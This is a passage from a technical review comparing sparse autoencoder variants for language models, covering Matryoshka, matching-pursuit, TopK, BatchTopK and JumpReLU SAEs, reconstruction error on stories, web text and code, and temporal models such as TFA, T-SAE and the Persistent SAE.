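Here x̂_w is the reconstruction from the first w latents, and the sum runs over the sizes of the nested dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, for example, Chanin used sizes of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768.

The small dictionary is meant to hold general concepts while the larger ones add detail. An ordinary SAE can use fewer active latents by merging a general concept with a more specific one. Suppose the activation for "pig" contains one direction for mammals and another for pigs. A single latent that points along their sum can reconstruct both, so the mammal latent can stay inactive on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption and consider it undesirable because the mammal latent then has arbitrary exceptions.

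A Matryoshka SAE is less able to do this. If the small dictionary contains a mammal latent but no pig latent, it must use the mammal latent to reconstruct pigs. The full dictionary then uses two latents where an ordinary SAE could use one, which leaves fewer for the rest of the activation.

Matryoshka nesting makes reconstruction somewhat worse at a low L0. Karvonen and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK selection, so comparing it with their ordinary BatchTopK SAE nearly isolates the effect of nesting. Below an L0 of 100, ordinary BatchTopK ranked first for reconstruction and the Matryoshka version ranked fifth, behind TopK, JumpReLU and Gated but ahead of p-annealing and ReLU. They describe the loss in reconstruction as slight.

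At L0s from 100 to 500, the Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as most other kinds. One possible reason, illustrated by the pig example, is that one additional latent is 5% of the active latents at an L0 of 20 but only 0.5% at an L0 of 200. Karvonen and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the pattern they found.

Matryoshka SAEs trade some reconstruction quality for other properties, and they did best on several tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts. Someone who chose an SAE by reconstruction at an L0 of 50 would not pick them.

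Gao and colleagues found a similar but smaller drop in reconstruction quality when they trained one SAE to work at two levels of sparsity. Their Multi-TopK loss is the error with k active latents plus one-eighth of the error with four times as many. The SAE could use many more latents than k without the sharp rise in error that ordinary TopK SAEs showed, but at k it did slightly worse than ordinary TopK.

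### Matching-pursuit SAEs

Matching pursuit is a method for choosing the latents one at a time. Costa and colleagues (2025) proposed SAEs that use it as their encoder. The basic procedure is older, since Mallat and Zhang published it in 1993:

1. Compare the activation with every direction in the dictionary and choose the direction that matches it best.
2. Subtract that direction, multiplied by its strength, from the activation.
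3. Compare what remains with the dictionary again, and repeat until enough latents are active.

In the three-dimensional example, matching pursuit first chooses d₁ with the value 4, which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 1). The scores of d₁ and d₂ are now both 0, so it chooses d₃ and reconstructs the activation exactly, without separate encoder directions.

An ordinary encoder can avoid double counting in that example because there are only three directions in three dimensions. A real dictionary has far more directions than dimensions, so the encoder can't make each latent insensitive to all the others. Matching pursuit avoids the problem by subtracting what it has already reconstructed before it chooses the next latent, but it can't undo a poor early choice. It also compares the remainder with the whole dictionary at every step, so choosing 32 latents takes about 32 times as many comparisons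 as scoring all the latents once.

The slower search that Engels and colleagues ran on trained SAEs gives some reason to expect lower error from a sequential encoder. But it doesn't show how a matching-pursuit SAE compares with BatchTopK when each learns its own dictionary at the same L0.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activations, including matching-pursuit, ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. All have 4,096 latents, with L0 targets from 15 to 45. But the experiment was meant to test the benchmarks against known features, not to rank the encoders by reconstruction. Whether matching pursuit reconstructs better than the standard variants is therefore less settled than how ReLU compares with TopK.

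### Whether seeds and tuning could explain the small gaps

The gap between ReLU and the leading variants is very unlikely to be due to chance in a few training runs, because different teams have found it on different language models, across dictionary sizes and a wide range of L0. The gaps between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are less certain.

Random seeds probably matter less for reconstruction than for most other scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested this with four kinds of Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries they sampled at each training step. Each kind was trained from three seeds on layer 12 activations of Gemma 2 2B, using 300 million tokens. Only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish differences between the kinds from chance variation. These included all four reconstruction measures (squared error, explained variance, KL divergence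 and cross-entropy), though the differences were small.

Another experiment in the same paper compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at k = 50 and k = 100 over 1.5 billion tokens of training. The reconstruction measures varied 8 to 14 times as much between the SAEs as within them, according to the paper's signal-to-noise ratio. Squared error separated the SAEs more clearly than any other kind of metric. But the experiment used only one seed per SAE and the differences in k were large, so it is weaker evidence about SAEs that perform similarly.

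Together, these results make it plausible that a few seeds could detect a small difference between TopK and BatchTopK. They don't show that such a difference exists, because neither experiment included TopK. Bussmann and colleagues don't mention repeating any of their runs with other seeds.

BatchTopK had a lower NMSE than TopK at three values of k on each of two language models. If the two encoders were equally good and the six comparisons were independent, BatchTopK would have the lower NMSE in all six only once in 64 times. Karvonen and colleagues then found the same order at an L0 below 100. Their study isn't fully independent, since Neel Nanda is an author of both papers, but the SAEs, the training text and most of the team were different.

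A consistent advantage could still come from the training recipe. This is less of a concern when comparing TopK with BatchTopK. They differ only in how they rank latents, so a learning rate that suits one probably suits the other fairly well. JumpReLU has a different loss and additional settings, including the initial threshold, the width of the training window and λ, so one recipe is less likely to suit JumpReLU and TopK equally well.

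Tuning could also have favoured JumpReLU in *Jumping Ahead*, where its lead was slight. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their SAEs without momentum, an optimiser setting that carries part of each update into the next, after finding that lower momentum slightly improved JumpReLU's curves. They don't report a similar search for TopK.

Small mismatches in L0 can be just as important. The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to TopK SAEs on GPT-4 predicts that raising k from 32 to 35 lowers NMSE by about 0.006 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents. That is more than the difference of a few thousandths between TopK and BatchTopK in *Priors in Time*. Of the three variants, only TopK fixes L0 exactly, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty-based SAEs may have missed their intended L0.

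BatchTopK's lead over TopK at a low L0 is therefore probably real but small. How JumpReLU compares with both is still unclear, because its ranking changes with the language model, the measure and the training recipe. Settling this would require tuning each variant separately, measuring L0 on the test tokens and repeating the runs with several seeds.

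## Testing on stories, web text and code

Someone studying how a language model writes code can't tell from average errors on general text whether SAE variants rank the same way on code. *Priors in Time* scored the same ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs separately on stories, web text and code. ReLU had the highest error and BatchTopK the lowest on every kind of text. But the error differed more between kinds of text than between TopK and BatchTopK, so comparing a TopK score from one kind of text with a BatchTopK score from another can easily put the two in the wrong order.

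### Why the same SAE scores differently on different text

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and the mix of training text determines what they represent. A latent lowers the average training error by

p × g

where p is the share of training tokens on which the latent is active, and g is the squared error it removes on an average one of those tokens. Suppose a latent for Python indentation would be active on 5% of code tokens, but code makes up only 2% of the training text. The latent would then be active on 0.1% of training tokens. To lower the error as much as a latent that is active on 1% of them, it would have to remove ten times as much error each time. A dictionary trained on this mix will probably lack many such latents, which raises the error on code.

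Training also fits the decoder's constant vector, b_dec, to the training text. On text with a different mean activation, every activation contains an offset that b_dec doesn't cover, so the SAE must either use some of its active latents to represent the offset or leave it in the error. If the offset's squared length is 5% of the activations' average squared length, leaving it in the error adds about 0.05 to the NMSE against zero, assuming the rest of the error is unrelated to the offset.

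The number of latents needed for a good reconstruction can also differ between domains. Unlike TopK SAEs, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs can use more latents on harder text.

Explained variance compares the squared error with the variance of the activations, so it can change with the text even if the error stays the same. Suppose the mean activations of two domains point in opposite directions, each with a squared length of 4, and the activations in each domain have a variance of 6 around their own mean. If the SAE's squared error is 1, its explained variance is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, in each domain. When the domains are pooled in equal amounts, the means cancel out, the variance rises to 10, and the explained variance becomes 0.90. A score on mixed text can therefore be higher than the score on every domain in the mixture.

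### Running the test

1. Train each SAE once, then freeze everything, including the BatchTopK threshold and the factor that normalises the activations. Recomputing this factor for each domain would rescale the activations but not the biases or the threshold, so different latents might become active.
2. Collect a held-out set for each domain, without passages that also occur in the SAE's training text. Use the same passage length and number of tokens in every set, and leave out the beginning-of-sequence token.
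3. Run every SAE on the same tokens, and record the squared error and L0 for each domain.
4. Divide the squared error by a baseline from the same domain, and state which one. To compare the absolute error between domains, also divide by one fixed number, such as the average squared length of the training activations.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole passages. Tokens from the same passage have related activations, so treating them as independent would make the result look too certain.

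If a BatchTopK SAE's L0 differs from k in some domain, the most thorough solution is to plot a separate sparsity–reconstruction curve for each domain and compare it with TopK's at equal measured L0. Adjusting the threshold until L0 equals k in each domain is quicker, but it tests a modified SAE instead of the one people would use.

Scoring both SAEs on the same passages makes small gaps easier to detect, because a difficult passage usually raises both errors. Suppose the difference in NMSE between two SAEs has a standard deviation of 0.03 from one passage to the next. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.003 with 100 passages and just under 0.001 with 1,000. These standard errors reflect chance in the choice of passages but not in training.

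### The scores on Gemma 2 2B

The SAEs in *Priors in Time* learned from the Pile, which includes both web pages and code, so neither domain was entirely new to them. The scores are the same in the 2025 preprint and the ICLR 2026 version:

| Text | NMSE, ReLU | NMSE, TopK | NMSE, BatchTopK | Explained variance, ReLU | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
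| Stories | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Web text | 0.19 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

(The paper's own model, TFA, appears in the same comparison with scores close to BatchTopK's.)

The ReLU SAE's NMSE is 29 to 37% higher than that of the other two SAEs. The paper gives ReLU's figure to only two decimal places, so the true range could be as wide as 25 to 41%. The ReLU SAE also has a slightly higher L0, so the gap would probably be even larger at equal sparsity.

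BatchTopK's NMSE is lower than TopK's by 0.003 on stories and by 0.005 on web text and code, a reduction of about 2 to 3.5%. Its explained variance is 0.01 higher on stories and web text and the same on code, though rounding could hide a difference of that size.

BatchTopK led in all three domains, but this is weaker evidence for it than three separate experiments would be, because the scores all come from the same trained SAEs. If the BatchTopK SAE started from a good random seed, it would probably lead on all three kinds of text. The results suggest that its lead doesn't depend much on the kind of text, but the gap might be different for another pair of SAEs.

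Differences in L0, which is not reported separately for each domain, could also explain the lead. Judging by the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted, an L0 about 10% above k could be enough to produce it.

All three SAEs have their lowest NMSE on web text. TopK's NMSE is 0.011 higher on stories than on web text, which is more than twice the largest gap between TopK and BatchTopK on the same type of text. BatchTopK has a lower error than TopK on both stories and web text, but comparing its 0.152 on stories with TopK's 0.144 on web text would make TopK look better.

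### Whether the mean activation explains the gap between domains

Explained variance differs much more between domains than NMSE does. TopK's NMSE is 8% higher on stories than on web text, but the share of variance it leaves unexplained is 32% higher (0.29 compared with 0.22).

A larger mean activation on stories could cause this, provided that the NMSE uses zero as its baseline. Dividing the NMSE by the unexplained variance then cancels the squared error:

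NMSE / (1 − explained variance) = E‖x − μ‖² / E‖x‖² = 1 − ‖μ‖² / E‖x‖²

The fraction ‖μ‖² / E‖x‖² is the share of the activations' average squared length that the mean accounts for. It depends only on the activations, so if the explanation is right, the scores of all three SAEs should imply the same share within each domain. The published scores imply these values:

| Text | From ReLU | From TopK | From BatchTopK |
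|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Code | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The values from TopK and BatchTopK agree within rounding error in every domain, with the mean's share at about 46% on stories, 34% on web text and 39% on code. A large share on stories is plausible because simple stories resemble one another, and whatever their activations have in common becomes part of the mean. If the mean had the same share on stories as on web text, TopK's explained variance on stories would be 0.76 instead of 0.71. Its explained variance on web text is 0.78. The mean's larger share on stories would therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the two domains, and the higher squared error on stories would account for the rest.

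ReLU doesn't fit as well. On stories, its implied share is higher than the other two even with the most favourable rounding of the scores, and it is also the highest in the other domains. So at least one of the two published measures must differ from the simple formula assumed here, as the scores of TFA's novel part also suggested.

The size of the mean is still a reasonable explanation for most of the gap. Testing this directly only requires running Gemma on the three sets of text and computing ‖μ‖² and E‖x‖² for each, without an SAE.

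### The layer, k and dictionary size

The tables in *Priors in Time* have no error bars, and all the scores come from one language model. The preprint gives two different layers for Gemma, 12 and 15, but 15 is almost certainly a mistake. The preprint's discussion of layer choice gives 12 for Gemma and 15 only for Llama-3.1-8B. Neuronpedia's *Temporal Feature Analysis*, a page for browsing the released models, also lists "15-temporal-res" under Llama.

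Placing the scores on another paper's sparsity–reconstruction curve also requires k and the dictionary size. Neuronpedia labels the TFA release "Residual - 16k", which suggests about 16,000 latents, but that label may not apply to the standard SAEs. An appendix to *Priors in Time* reports about 10,000 latents in use in a TFA model on Gemma, which is compatible with a dictionary of 16,000 but doesn't confirm it. The missing values may be in the training code or in the models that Ekdeep Singh Lubana, the paper's first author, uploaded to Hugging Face, including one called "temporalSAEs_gemma".

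### Moving from a base model to a chat model

An SAE can also be used on a modified version of the language model it was trained on. Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by training it further on instructions and conversations. This training changes the model's weights, so the same text produces different activations.

Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models. *Priors in Time* cites their work more cautiously, as arguing that SAEs "partially" transfer. One of its own experiments relied on this transfer, applying SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to the instruction-tuned version. The test text was the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations from the Ultrachat dataset. The researchers studied the geometry of the codes, not the reconstruction error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking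 of ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK holds for chat.

An experiment like this changes both the text and the weights. To separate their effects, a researcher could run both language models on both web text and conversations and measure the same SAE's reconstruction error in all four cases. If the error is higher on conversations in both models, the text is at least partly responsible. If it is higher in the chat model on both kinds of text, the change in weights is at least partly responsible.

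More recent releases don't rely on transfer alone. Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, came out in December 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE trained on a base model has a second version fine-tuned for the instruction-tuned model. Google DeepMind (2025) says the chat tools can be used to study behaviours such as refusals and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning can keep the latents that already transfer and adjust the rest, which should require much less training than starting again. Releasing both versions suggests that the developers expected a benefit on chat models, but doesn't show how large it is.

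### Training on a single domain

Another option is to train an SAE only on text from the domain of interest. In the Python example, the indentation latent would be active on 5% of training tokens instead of 0.1%, so a run of 1 billion tokens would provide 50 million to learn it from instead of 1 million. The dictionary would also no longer need latents for recipes or legal contracts, which would leave more room for latents like this one.

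The GPT-4 scaling law gives a rough idea of how much this could help. If a general SAE with 131,072 latents uses an eighth of them for code, a code-only SAE of the same size could represent code about as well as a general SAE with eight times as many latents. At k = 32, an eightfold increase in latents lowers the predicted NMSE from 0.42 to 0.36. The gain could be smaller, because code also contains English comments and general patterns that both SAEs need to represent. Training only on code also wouldn't reduce the part of the error that doesn't fall with dictionary size in the fitted law.

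Comparing a specialised SAE with a general one can easily be unfair, even on the same test set. If both train on 1 billion tokens and code makes up 2% of the general mix, the general SAE trains on only 20 million tokens of code. Some of the specialised SAE's lead may then come from training on more code rather than from specialisation.

Training on a small domain can also mean repeating the same text many times. An SAE trained for 1 billion tokens on a collection of 10 million would train on each passage 100 times, so it could learn details of those particular passages. Its training error would then understate its error on new text from the same domain.

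Activations from a narrow domain tend to have a larger mean relative to their variance, which lowers explained variance for any given NMSE against zero. A specialised SAE could therefore have a lower explained variance on its own domain than a general SAE has on web text, even if it reconstructs the domain much better than the general SAE would. A fair comparison requires running both SAEs on the same held-out text from the domain. Testing both on general text as well shows how much worse the specialised SAE is outside its domain.

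### How position in the passage affects the error

SAEs reconstruct the first tokens of a passage more easily than later ones, and *Priors in Time* offers a possible reason. It measured how many directions the activations at each position use, by comparing activations at the same position in different passages. With x and x′ as two such activations scaled to length 1, its measure of intrinsic dimension is

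d = 1 / E[(x · x′)²]

d equals n if the activations' squared length is spread evenly over n perpendicular directions, and is close to 1 if most activations point in nearly the same direction. In both Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, d rose steadily with position in the passage, but it stayed almost constant when the researchers shuffled the activations within each passage. Later activations therefore seem to contain a wider range of information, which is expected if the language model accumulates context over the passage.

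These measurements can be used to check the estimate that the mean accounts for about 34% of the average squared length on web text. If that estimate is right, the average of (x · x′)² is at least about 0.34², or 0.12, and d couldn't be much higher than 9. But *Priors in Time* plots values of d of about 90 or more. Both can be right only if the researchers subtracted the mean before calculating d. They did this in a related analysis of how well earlier activations predict later ones, but their description of d doesn't mention it. If they didn't subtract it, the mean is probably too small to explain the gap in explained variance between domains.

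A rising intrinsic dimension is a particular problem for TopK, which uses k latents at every position. *Priors in Time* argues that BatchTopK shares the assumption behind this, because its constraint treats all positions alike. However, the constraint only fixes the average number of latents per token, so the encoder can use fewer on early tokens and more on later ones. BatchTopK's lead over TopK might therefore be larger on long passages than on short ones. Plotting the error and L0 of both SAEs against position would help test this, because scores averaged over all positions can't show whether the gap changes with position.

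Position can also create a false difference between domains, since stories are often shorter than source files. Suppose an SAE has an NMSE of 0.12 on the first 100 tokens of any passage and 0.16 on later tokens, regardless of domain, and that all activations have the same norm. It would score 0.12 on stories of 100 tokens and (100 × 0.12 + 400 × 0.16)/500 = 0.152 on code files of 500 tokens, only because the code files are longer.

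This effect can't easily explain why the SAEs in *Priors in Time* did worse on stories than on web text. Another experiment in the paper used stories of up to 100 tokens from the TinyStories dataset. If the stories behind the NMSE scores were similarly short and the web passages were longer, position would have favoured the stories, and the gap between the two domains would be wider at equal positions.

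## Whether temporal models match the standard variants

The SAEs compared so far encode every token separately. Three newer models use token order: Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), the Temporal Sparse Autoencoder (T-SAE) and the Persistent SAE. In tests with about 20 newly active latents per token, the Persistent SAE reconstructed activations about as well as BatchTopK, and T-SAE did slightly worse. TFA matched BatchTopK in its developers' tests but did much worse in another team's. Its latent code also isn't sparse in the usual sense, so it's hard to say what a fair comparison would be.

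### How much earlier tokens reveal about an activation

Lubana and colleagues tested how well the earlier activations in a passage account for the current one. After subtracting the mean, they found the point closest to the current activation in the span of the earlier ones, which contains every vector that can be made by scaling them and adding the results. Across many passages, these points captured up to 80% of the activations' variance when the span was built from 500 earlier activations.

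Even 500 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space span a subspace that captures about 22% of the variance on average (500/2,304). The conference version of *Priors in Time* plots a baseline of random directions. A stricter baseline would use 500 activations from an unrelated passage. These might capture well over 22% without any shared context, because activations from different texts tend to vary along some of the same directions.

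The 80% also doesn't measure how well earlier activations predict the current one, because the method fits its coefficients to that current activation. For example, the earlier activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, so they account for 100% of any two-dimensional activation that follows, even a random one.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo and colleagues looked for the influence of context in individual latents. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and measured how strongly later activations pointed along a latent's direction after that latent had been active. In ordinary documents, this alignment faded slowly. Their fitted curve implies that it was still about 17% as strong after 256 tokens as after one. In a control text assembled from sentences of unrelated documents, the corresponding figure was below 1%.

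They then tested whether earlier latents could improve an SAE's reconstruction of the current activation. They kept the SAE fixed and added the latents from τ tokens earlier, each multiplied by its own learned weight:

corrected reconstruction = x̂(t) + W_dec (w ⊙ z(t − τ))

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With latents from one token earlier, the correction removed 0.89% of the BatchTopK SAE's squared error on Pythia and about 0.4% on Gemma. With latents from 16 tokens earlier, the reduction on Gemma fell to about 0.02%. When the earlier latents came from shuffled documents, the correction didn't reduce the error.

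The gain therefore depends on real context, but it is tiny. If an SAE has an explained variance of 0.73, removing 0.4% of its error raises this to 0.731. One reason the gain is so small is that an ordinary SAE's input already reflects the preceding text. A temporal model can still reconstruct better if it carries over content from earlier tokens without using active latents for it, or if it learns a better dictionary.

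### How TFA divides an activation

TFA carries over content with an attention layer, like those in a language model. It encodes each activation as follows:

1. Compare every activation in the passage with the dictionary directions, and pass the scores through a linear map and a ReLU. This gives each token a dense encoding.
2. Use attention to compare the current token's encoding with those of earlier tokens. Each earlier token gets a weight, and a weighted average of information from those tokens becomes the predictive code, z_p.
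3. Decode the predictive code with the dictionary D and subtract the result from the activation, which leaves x − D z_p.
4. Encode this remainder with TopK or BatchTopK to get the sparse novel code, z_n.
5. Add the two codes and decode them to get the reconstruction, x̂ = D(z_p + z_n).

Training minimises the error of the sum, averaged over tokens:

loss = ‖x − D(z_p + z_n)‖² + λR(z_n)

R is a sparsity penalty on the novel code and is zero with TopK or BatchTopK. The loss does not penalise the size or density of the predictive code.

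The predictive code's content comes from earlier tokens, but the current activation helps determine the attention weights, so the code isn't a pure forecast. In the version that Luo and colleagues trained, TFA also rescales the predictive code to fit the current activation as closely as possible.

Predicting part of an activation from earlier ones can reduce the reconstruction error. For example, suppose the dictionary directions are the three coordinate axes, the two earlier activations are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and the current activation is (2, 1, 3). An ordinary TopK SAE with k = 1 keeps only the 3, so its squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. If TFA gives each earlier activation a weight of 1/2, its predictive part is (2, 1, 0). The remainder is (0, 0, 3), which one latent reconstructs exactly.

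With one sparse latent each, TFA has an error of 0 and TopK has an error of 5. But TFA's total code has three non-zero entries, and an ordinary SAE with k = 3 would also have an error of 0. TFA is therefore better in this example only if the two entries in its predictive code don't count toward sparsity.

### TFA's scores on stories, web text and code

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA on the same data from Gemma 2 2B as their standard SAEs. They also trained a prediction-only version, which has no novel code.

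| Text | NMSE, TFA | Difference from BatchTopK | NMSE, prediction only | Explained variance, TFA | Explained variance, prediction only | Predictive code's share of norm in TFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.139 | 0.013 lower | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 76.2% |
| Web text | 0.139 | None | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 80.5% |
| Code | 0.152 | 0.003 higher | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 74.2% |

TFA reconstructs stories better than BatchTopK does, web text about equally well, and code slightly worse. Its NMSE on stories is about 9% lower, a much larger gap than that between BatchTopK and TopK. Lubana and colleagues present these scores as a "sanity check" that TFA performs on par with SAEs, and don't claim that it reconstructs better.

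TFA's lead over BatchTopK on stories is smaller in explained variance than in NMSE. Allowing for rounding, TFA leaves at most 7% less variance unexplained, while its NMSE is at least 7.9% lower. The scores of TFA's separate parts suggest that the paper's explained variance leaves out the average error. If so, some of TFA's NMSE advantage could come from reducing that error. TFA averages over earlier tokens in the same passage, so it can supply the part of a domain's mean activation that the decoder's constant vector doesn't cover, without using any sparse latents. The mean activation also seems to be largest on stories, which fits this explanation, but measuring the average error directly would be a better test.

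The prediction-only version explains 29 to 40% of the variance, far less than the 80% from the span test. The span test uses the best possible coefficients for each activation, whereas an attention layer has to compute its weights with a learned rule. So this layer can't recover half or more of the variance that the earlier activations could explain.

In the complete TFA model, the predictive code contributes about three-quarters or more of the reconstruction's norm. Lubana and colleagues consider this in line with the 80% from the span test, but the two figures measure different things because the share of norm includes the mean and the span test excludes it. The predictive code alone explains only 11 to 17% of the variance, so much of its norm probably comes from content that hardly changes between tokens.

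### Competition between the two codes

TFA's loss rewards only the accuracy of the two codes' combined reconstruction, so either code can take over part of the reconstruction from the other. Lubana and colleagues describe three phases in training. At first, the novel code does most of the reconstruction, because copying the current activation is easier than predicting it. The predictive code then improves as the dictionary does, and training becomes chaotic. In a successful run, the predictive code finally takes over most of the reconstruction.

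In some runs, the novel code suddenly took over the reconstruction again and left the predictive code useless. This happened rarely on Gemma but often on Llama-3.1-8B, where switching the novel code from TopK to BatchTopK made training stable. Lubana and colleagues suggest a more fundamental fix but don't report testing it. The loss would be split into two terms, one training the predictive code to reconstruct the activation by itself and the other training the novel code to reconstruct only the remainder.

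The layer matters too. The researchers trained their main models on activations from about halfway through the language model. When they tried layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through, the predictive code no longer dominated. They suggest that late layers discard context the model doesn't need for the next token, and that ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better. So although TFA matches BatchTopK at the middle layer of Gemma, it may not do so at other layers. However, the researchers did little tuning and expect better versions of TFA to follow.

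### How to count a dense code

The main objection to TFA's scores is that the predictive code has no limit on its number of active latents. Luo and colleagues trained TFA with 16,384 latents and allowed 20 active latents per token in the novel code. Counting both codes, an average token had about 2,660 non-zero entries on Pythia-160M and 3,678 on Gemma 2 2B. Both figures exceed the number of dimensions in the activation (768 and 2,304), so reconstruction would be trivial if the encoder could set every entry freely. Luo and colleagues left TFA out of their main comparison because its scores aren't directly comparable with those of a sparse code.

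They also tested how much TFA depends on all these entries by letting the decoder use only those that contribute most to the reconstruction. On Gemma, the explained variance fell from 0.623 with the full code to 0.369 with the top 320 entries and 0.294 with the top 20, so TFA's reconstruction depends on many entries rather than a small set. A BatchTopK SAE scored 0.717 with its top 20.

A second objection is that TFA is much larger than an ordinary SAE. Luo and colleagues count about 1.07 billion parameters in TFA's attention layer, equal to four square matrices with 16,384 rows each. On Gemma, TFA has about 1.11 billion parameters in total, while an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents has 75.5 million. On Pythia, where the ordinary SAE is smaller, TFA is 43 times as large.

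The attention layer may not need to be this large. Lubana and colleagues found that TFA reconstructed about as well when they reduced the dimensions inside the layer, but they gave no scores and didn't explore this further. If each of the four matrices connected the 16,384 latents to 256 dimensions, the layer would have about 17 million parameters.

They answer the density objection by arguing that the predictive code uses few directions, even though it uses many latents. They measured its effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the codes for a sequence of tokens mainly use. It was about 20 to 30 for the predictive code and 390 to 410 for the novel code. The predictive code used about 2,000 latents, and another 8,000 were used mainly in the novel code.

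The predictive code's low rank means that it is simpler than its thousands of entries suggest. However, adding its rank of 25 to a k of 20 to get an "effective L0" of 45 has no clear justification, because rank and L0 measure different things. An SAE that activates one latent per token, and a different one on each of 100 tokens, has an L0 of 1 and codes of rank 100. An SAE that produces an identical code on every token, with 3,000 active latents, has an L0 of 3,000 and a code of rank 1. TFA's own novel code has a rank of about 400 but far fewer active latents per token.

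The directions are also harder to interpret than an ordinary SAE's latents. Each of those latents has the same direction in every passage, so a person can study it once and recognise it later. But a low effective rank within one sequence doesn't guarantee that the same 20 or 30 directions recur in the next. Even if they do, each direction can be a mixture of many latents.

However, counting all of TFA's non-zero entries against it would be too strict. Once the earlier tokens are fixed, the current activation can change the predictive code only through the attention weights and the scaling factor. In a 256-token passage, a layer with four attention heads has at most 1,020 attention weights for the last token. The predictive code therefore has much less freedom than an ordinary code with 3,678 active latents, though it can have more than a code with 20.

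The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of how the rank-based count would affect the comparison. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, it predicts that adding 25 active latents lowers the error by about 10% if k was 20, and by about 4% if k was 64. TFA's error was 9% lower than BatchTopK's on stories, equal on web text and 2% higher on code. Even on this lenient count, BatchTopK with 25 extra active latents would probably have a lower error than TFA on web text and code, while on stories either could have the lower error.

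A direct test would add 25 always-available dense directions to an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, alongside its k sparse latents. If this SAE matched TFA, the extra directions would be enough to explain TFA's score without context. If TFA had a lower error, the earlier tokens would be contributing something that the extra directions can't provide.

### T-SAE changes the training but not the encoder

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduces a different method, T-SAE, which uses the order of the tokens only in training. T-SAE encodes each activation separately with an ordinary BatchTopK encoder, so its L0 is directly comparable with that of other SAEs. The conference version of *Priors in Time* calls TFA "Temporal SAE", but Luo and colleagues use that name for T-SAE.

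It assigns the first 20% of its latents to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group. The high-level latents should represent things that stay the same for many tokens, such as the topic, and the low-level latents should represent things that change quickly, such as grammar. The loss has three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂‖² + α × contrastive loss

Here x̂_high is the reconstruction from the high-level latents alone, and x̂ is the reconstruction from all the latents. Without the last term, this would be the loss of a Matryoshka SAE with two nested dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues set α to 1.

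To compute the contrastive loss, they load the activations in adjacent pairs and mix pairs from different texts in each batch. Let z(t) be the high-level latents on a token, let s be cosine similarity, and let i and j number the pairs. The loss for pair i is

−log [ exp s(zᵢ(t), zᵢ(t−1)) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ(t), zⱼ(t−1)) ]

This term is low when a token's high-level latents are more similar to the previous token's than to those of tokens from other pairs. A matching term swaps the roles of the two tokens in each pair. With two pairs in a batch, a similarity of 0.9 within a pair and 0.1 between pairs gives a loss of 0.37. If the high-level latents were the same on every token, all the similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69, so an SAE can't minimise the loss by making these latents constant.

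None of this gives the decoder extra information at test time, and the added terms pull training away from minimising the error of the full reconstruction. The scores show a small cost. All the SAEs had about 16,000 latents and k = 20:

| SAE | Explained variance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | Cosine similarity, Pythia-160M | Cosine similarity, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
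| Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

(These explained variances, and those from Luo and colleagues, come from the formula that leaves out the average error. It should make little difference here, because both teams trained and tested on the Pile.)

T-SAE is 0.01 behind BatchTopK in every column. On Gemma, it leaves about 4% more variance unexplained, though because the figures are rounded to two decimal places, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 8%.

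The contrastive loss may account for much of the gap. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced it on Pythia with a plain penalty on the difference between adjacent tokens' high-level latents, explained variance rose by 0.01 and the share of working latents rose by 6 percentage points. Changing the size of the high-level group had little effect on explained variance, which stayed the same with 10% of the latents and fell by 0.01 with 50%. Explained variance also stayed the same when they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the previous one.

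Luo and colleagues later trained T-SAE themselves and found a larger gap on Gemma, where it scored 0.70 and BatchTopK scored 0.73. Dead latents in BatchTopK may have narrowed the gap in Bhalla and colleagues' test on Gemma, where only 66% of its latents were active on the test data, compared with 78% of T-SAE's. In the later test, 92% of BatchTopK's latents were active, compared with 75% of T-SAE's. Luo and colleagues also gave the two reconstruction terms weights of 0.2 and 0.8, while Bhalla and colleagues' published loss weights them equally.

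### The Persistent SAE gives each latent a memory

A Persistent SAE starts with an ordinary BatchTopK encoder, which produces a sparse code a(t) for the current token. It then mixes this code with a running state, h, that it carries from token to token. For each latent j,

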